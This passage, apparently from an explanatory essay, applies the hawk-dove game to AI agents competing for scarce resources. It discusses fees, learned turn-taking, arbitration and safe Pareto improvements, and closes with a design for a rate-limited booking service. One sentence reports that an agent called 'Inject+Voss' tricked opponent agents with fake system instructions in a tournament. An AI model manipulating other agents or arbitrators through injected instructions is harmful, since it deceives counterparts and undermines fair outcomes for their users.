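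*An Evolutionary Game approach for the design of congestion control protocols*, by Altman, ElAzouzi and colleagues, models aggressive and peaceful versions of TCP, which controls how fast computers send data over the Internet. On wireless devices, resending lost data drains the battery. The equilibrium share of aggressive connections falls linearly as users give more weight to these losses. But the share settles only if the speed at which agents adjust, multiplied by the delay in their payoff data, stays below a threshold.

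With V = 2, C = 10 and the standard speed, their formula gives 1.96 units of time as the longest delay possible before the mixture starts to swing. A charge of 0.5 on every aggressive act raises that limit to 3.5. A charge of 5 on each side of a clash lowers it to 1.7, because payoffs then react more sharply to the share of hawks. If developers retrain on old logs, a charge on clashes is therefore more likely to cause swings than a charge on every aggressive act.

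### Rules that replace the contest

A platform can also change the contest itself, for example by splitting the prize. If a prize of 2 becomes two separate prizes of 1, and a clash over either still does 10 units of damage, the share of hawks falls to 10 per cent and agents average 0.9 over the two contests. But if a clash over half the prize does half the damage, V/C stays the same and splitting has no effect. Some prizes, such as a particular seat on a particular flight, cannot be split at all.

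A first-come rule prevents fights if both agents trust the same clock. But users may then compete by paying for faster connections, so that whoever spends the most gets the resource. To avoid this, a platform can treat requests that arrive within the same second as simultaneous and choose among them at random.

Agents may also fight over who becomes the owner. Cigler (2013) examined this in a doctoral thesis on resource allocation, using a measure he calls the price of anonymity. This is the highest total payoff that any arrangement could achieve, divided by the expected total under a given convention. For the "bourgeois" convention, the ratio is infinite because the expected payoff is zero. A market-based convention does better because it reduces conflict.

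Queues and assigned turns depend less on speed, but the platform has to identify the user behind each request. Otherwise, a user can take five places in the queue by opening five accounts. Turns also go to waste if their holders have nothing to send, so the platform needs a way to reassign them.

### Learning to take turns

Agents can work out turns without anyone assigning them. Cigler and Faltings (2013), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, gave all agents a shared signal, such as a random number or a clock, that had nothing to do with the resource. Each agent keeps a table of what to do for each value of the signal, and updates it as follows:

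1. At first, the agent picks a random channel for every value of the signal.
2. If it collides with another agent, it gives up that channel for that value of the signal with a fixed probability.
3. If it has no channel for the current value, it watches one at random and claims it if it is free.

Once an agent has a channel to itself for some value of the signal, it keeps that channel for that value. Cigler and Faltings proved that the agents end up using every channel without collisions, and that the expected time to reach this state grows only polynomially with the numbers of agents, channels and signal values. They also report that another team implemented the method in a real wireless network and achieved two to three times the throughput of random access.

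Different agents win different signal values, so the more values there are, the more equal the shares. Cigler and Faltings measure equality with the Jain index, which is 1 when all shares are equal. With m signal values, N agents and a capacity of K, it is

mK/(mK + N − K).

Seven electric cars sharing two charging places would need 48 signal values to reach 0.95, while a hundred travel assistants sharing sixty places would need 13. General-purpose learning algorithms also found efficient arrangements in the simulations, but the same agents got the channel every time.

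With more signal values, agents also have more to learn, which makes their turn-taking easier to disrupt. In simulations with 32 agents and one channel, Cigler and Faltings had agents occasionally forget their tables and start again by transmitting all the time. With 32 signal values, turn-taking lost its advantage over random access when each agent had about a one in 1,000 chance of restarting in each round. With 160 values, a chance of about one in 10,000 was enough. A developer could cause this kind of disruption by updating its agents often and wiping their memory each time.

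Newcomers also made access unequal. When three quarters of the agents joined one by one and tried every slot, the last to arrive got about 4.5 times as much access as the first. When newcomers tried only as often as existing agents, they got about a fifth as much. A platform could avoid both outcomes by giving each newcomer a fair share of the slots.

The method also assumes that agents are willing to cooperate. If access requires neither energy nor a fee, an agent can keep transmitting until everyone else gives up. Cigler and Faltings conclude that using the resource has to require one or the other, so this requirement remains even when agents take turns.

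### Records, arbitrators and matching

A platform that can recognise agents over time can publish their records. Publishing broken agreements and the use of banned tactics is safer than publishing concessions, because agents known to yield attract hawks, and others give way to agents known to be stubborn.

Records work only if a new account is expensive. When 10 per cent of agents are hawks, a hawk that pays no charges earns 0.5 more per contest than a dove. If the platform needs 20 contests to identify and exclude a hawk, a new account must cost at least 10 to cancel the gain. Honest users pay this cost once, but it could keep out people who need an agent for only one purchase.

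A platform could also offer arbitration, since, as Anthropic points out, today's agents have no court to appeal to. Suppose an arbitrator splits the prize evenly whenever two agents both insist, and charges each of them a fee. If the fee is less than half the prize, an agent always does better by insisting than by yielding, so every agent insists and every contest goes to arbitration. Their average payoff is then 1 minus the fee, which is better than the original 0.8 only if the fee is below 0.2.

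An arbitrator could instead choose the more moderate of the two final demands. An agent that demands everything would then lose to one that asks for 60 per cent. The arbitrator needs to know roughly what the prize is worth to each side and must be able to resist manipulation. If the arbitrator is a language model, an agent might trick it with fake system instructions, as "Inject+Voss" did to its opponents in the MIT tournament.

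Finally, a platform can influence who meets whom. If agents meet their own type with an extra probability of 9 per cent, the share of hawks falls to 10 per cent and everyone averages 0.91. The platform has to infer types from past behaviour, so hawks gain from hiding their type. Users also have to accept the partners they are assigned, because hawks that can choose will avoid each other.

### When one developer trains its agents to yield

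A developer could train its own agents to yield, but other companies' agents might exploit them. That risk depends on market share and on whether rivals can recognise the yielding agents.

Suppose a company runs half of all agents and makes them all doves. If nobody can tell whose agent is whose, the rest of the market adjusts until 40 per cent of the other agents are hawks. This returns the overall share of hawks to 20 per cent, so the company hasn't reduced aggression. Its agents are no worse off for being doves, because all agents average a payoff of 0.8.

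If the company runs 90 per cent of agents, the overall share of hawks can't exceed 10 per cent. Its agents then average 0.9, which is more than before, but the remaining agents can all play hawk and average 1.4. Users have a reason to switch to a rival, and as they do, the share of hawks rises back to 20 per cent.

Exploitation is worse when rivals recognise the company's agents. If the company has half of the market, its doves get 1 from each other and nothing from outsiders, so they average 0.5. Identities, which make records possible, also let rivals target agents that yield. The company would do better to train its agents to play dove with each other and hawk 20 per cent of the time against outsiders, for an average of 0.9. The agents need a secure way to recognise each other, or outsiders will pose as them.

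A developer can also change what it rewards. Brunetti, El-Azouzi and Altman (2014), in *Altruism in groups*, show that the equilibrium of the hawk-dove game can change dramatically when the members of a group share one payoff. For example, suppose that several companies of equal size each train their agents to maximise the company's total, and that agents from all companies meet at random. If each company runs a fraction g of the agents, being more aggressive wins prizes from outsiders but causes more fights between its own agents. The two effects balance when

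p* = (V/C)(1 − g)/(1 + g).

With three companies, g is one third, the share of hawks falls to 10 per cent, and the average payoff is 0.95 without any fees. No company can raise its total payoff by training its agents differently. But an individual user can still gain by telling an agent to insist, partly at the expense of the company's other customers. The arrangement therefore works only if the developer limits such instructions.

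### When clashes become milder

Many improvements a designer would want, such as faster recovery from an overload, reduce the cost of conflict, C. Users also reduce it when they line up a second offer before negotiating. The agents then fight more often, so halving C from 10 to 5 lowers the average payoff from 0.8 to 0.6.

In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which could prevent this. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The users change their agents' instructions so that both users do at least as well as before, however the agents would have settled the original contest. For example, both could tell their agents to negotiate as though a clash still cost 10. The agents would insist as rarely as before, and each fight would do half the damage. Everyone would average 0.9, and nobody would need to predict which agent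 insists or yields.

This works only if both agents behave exactly as they did when they really lost 10 in a clash. Both users must also adopt the change and be able to check that the other has done so, because an agent that knows it now loses only 5 in a clash has reason to insist more.

Another difficulty is that users who compare real results will switch to hawks, because with 20 per cent hawks and a true cost of 5, a hawk earns 0.5 more per contest than a dove. The average payoff will then fall to 0.6 after all. To prevent this, developers would have to keep scoring their agents as though clashes cost 10, and users would have to choose agents by that score.

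A platform can get the same result with a fee. If it charges each side of a clash 2.5 and returns the money equally to all agents, a clash deters agents as much as before but wastes only 5. The share of hawks stays at 20 per cent and every agent's average payoff is 0.9. Hawks have no hidden advantage because they actually pay the fee, so the mixture also remains stable under selection.

### Whether language models respond to payoffs

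Fees and safe Pareto improvements both depend on agents responding predictably to payoffs. Han and colleagues tested a very simple version of this assumption by having five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with all penalties multiplied by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000. This scaling only changes the units, so cooperation should have stayed the same.

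Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated between 37 and 45 per cent of the time depending on the scale, and Grok 4.20 between 27 and 91 per cent. The other three models fell between these extremes. The models often changed in opposite directions, and the largest departures were at the small end of the scale.

Instructions about character were no more reliable. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after being told "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". At larger stakes, Claude and Gemini followed the description, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. A developer who tells agents they are cooperative could therefore make them more aggressive.

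These results are a bigger problem for safe Pareto improvements than for fees, because a model that treats the same game differently in different units may not negotiate as before under new instructions. The study didn't test fees or use hawk-dove payoffs, and a fee can work even if no model understands it. Agents that ignore the fee earn less, so users and developers replace them. This takes longer than if the agents responded to the fee themselves, and they keep paying it in the meantime. A platform should at least test a fee on the models its customers use, in the currency and number format the agents will see.

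### A design for a rate-limited service

Take the booking service that can handle sixty requests a minute and the hundred travel assistants that want to use it. Suppose that a booking is worth $1 to an assistant and that an overload costs each assistant that tried $1. As in the access model, independent assistants would overload the service in nearly half of all minutes and gain nothing on average. The following rules would avoid most of this:

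1. **One place per trip.** The service registers each traveller and counts all requests for the same trip as one, however many assistants or accounts send them.
2. **A draw every minute.** Each assistant sends one small message to enter, and the service draws sixty. The forty that miss out go first in the next minute. Nobody waits more than one extra minute, and assistants that keep asking gain 60 cents a minute on average.
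3. **Separate return times.** The service gives each refused assistant its own time to come back. If it only told them to try again later, copies of the same model might all choose the same moment.
4. **A charge for jumping the queue.** Suppose that 5 per cent of requests sent out of turn still get through, because some places go unused. Each is then worth 5 cents on average. If the service detects half of them, the charge has to exceed 10 cents, so it might set 15. It should forgive one late request per hour, since a slow connection can delay an honest assistant.
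5. **Equal refunds.** The service returns the money from charges to all registered travellers equally. Refunds per account would reward people for opening more accounts.

The service should also publish how long an assistant's record counts. In the bidding experiments by Yao and colleagues, agents behaved unstably when their prompts didn't say whether to plan for one round or many, wavering between short-term and long-term play.

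Model developers can train their assistants to respect return times. Users can limit an assistant's spending on charges, which also protects them if a faulty program sends thirty requests a second.

After launch, the most important figure is the difference in earnings, after charges, between assistants that jump the queue and those that don't. If queue-jumpers earn more while they are rare, they will probably spread, even if the service is running smoothly. The operator can check this early by sending in a few test assistants that deliberately break the rules, and should repeat the test whenever a widely used model changes.

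It should also track:

- requests per completed booking, separately for each model, to catch copies that act in unison
- the share of charges that fell on honest assistants, from a manual check of a random sample
- waiting times for each traveller, since a good average can hide people who never get a place
- delays for customers who book without an assistant, because they bear costs that the assistants' users ignore

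To choose the charge, the service could try 15 cents in some regions and 30 in others. It has to randomly assign whole regions, not individual assistants, because each assistant's results depend on what the others in its region do. The comparison should run until the share of queue-jumpers stops changing in both groups. Adjusting the charge every day using last month's data could produce swings like those the TCP model predicts.
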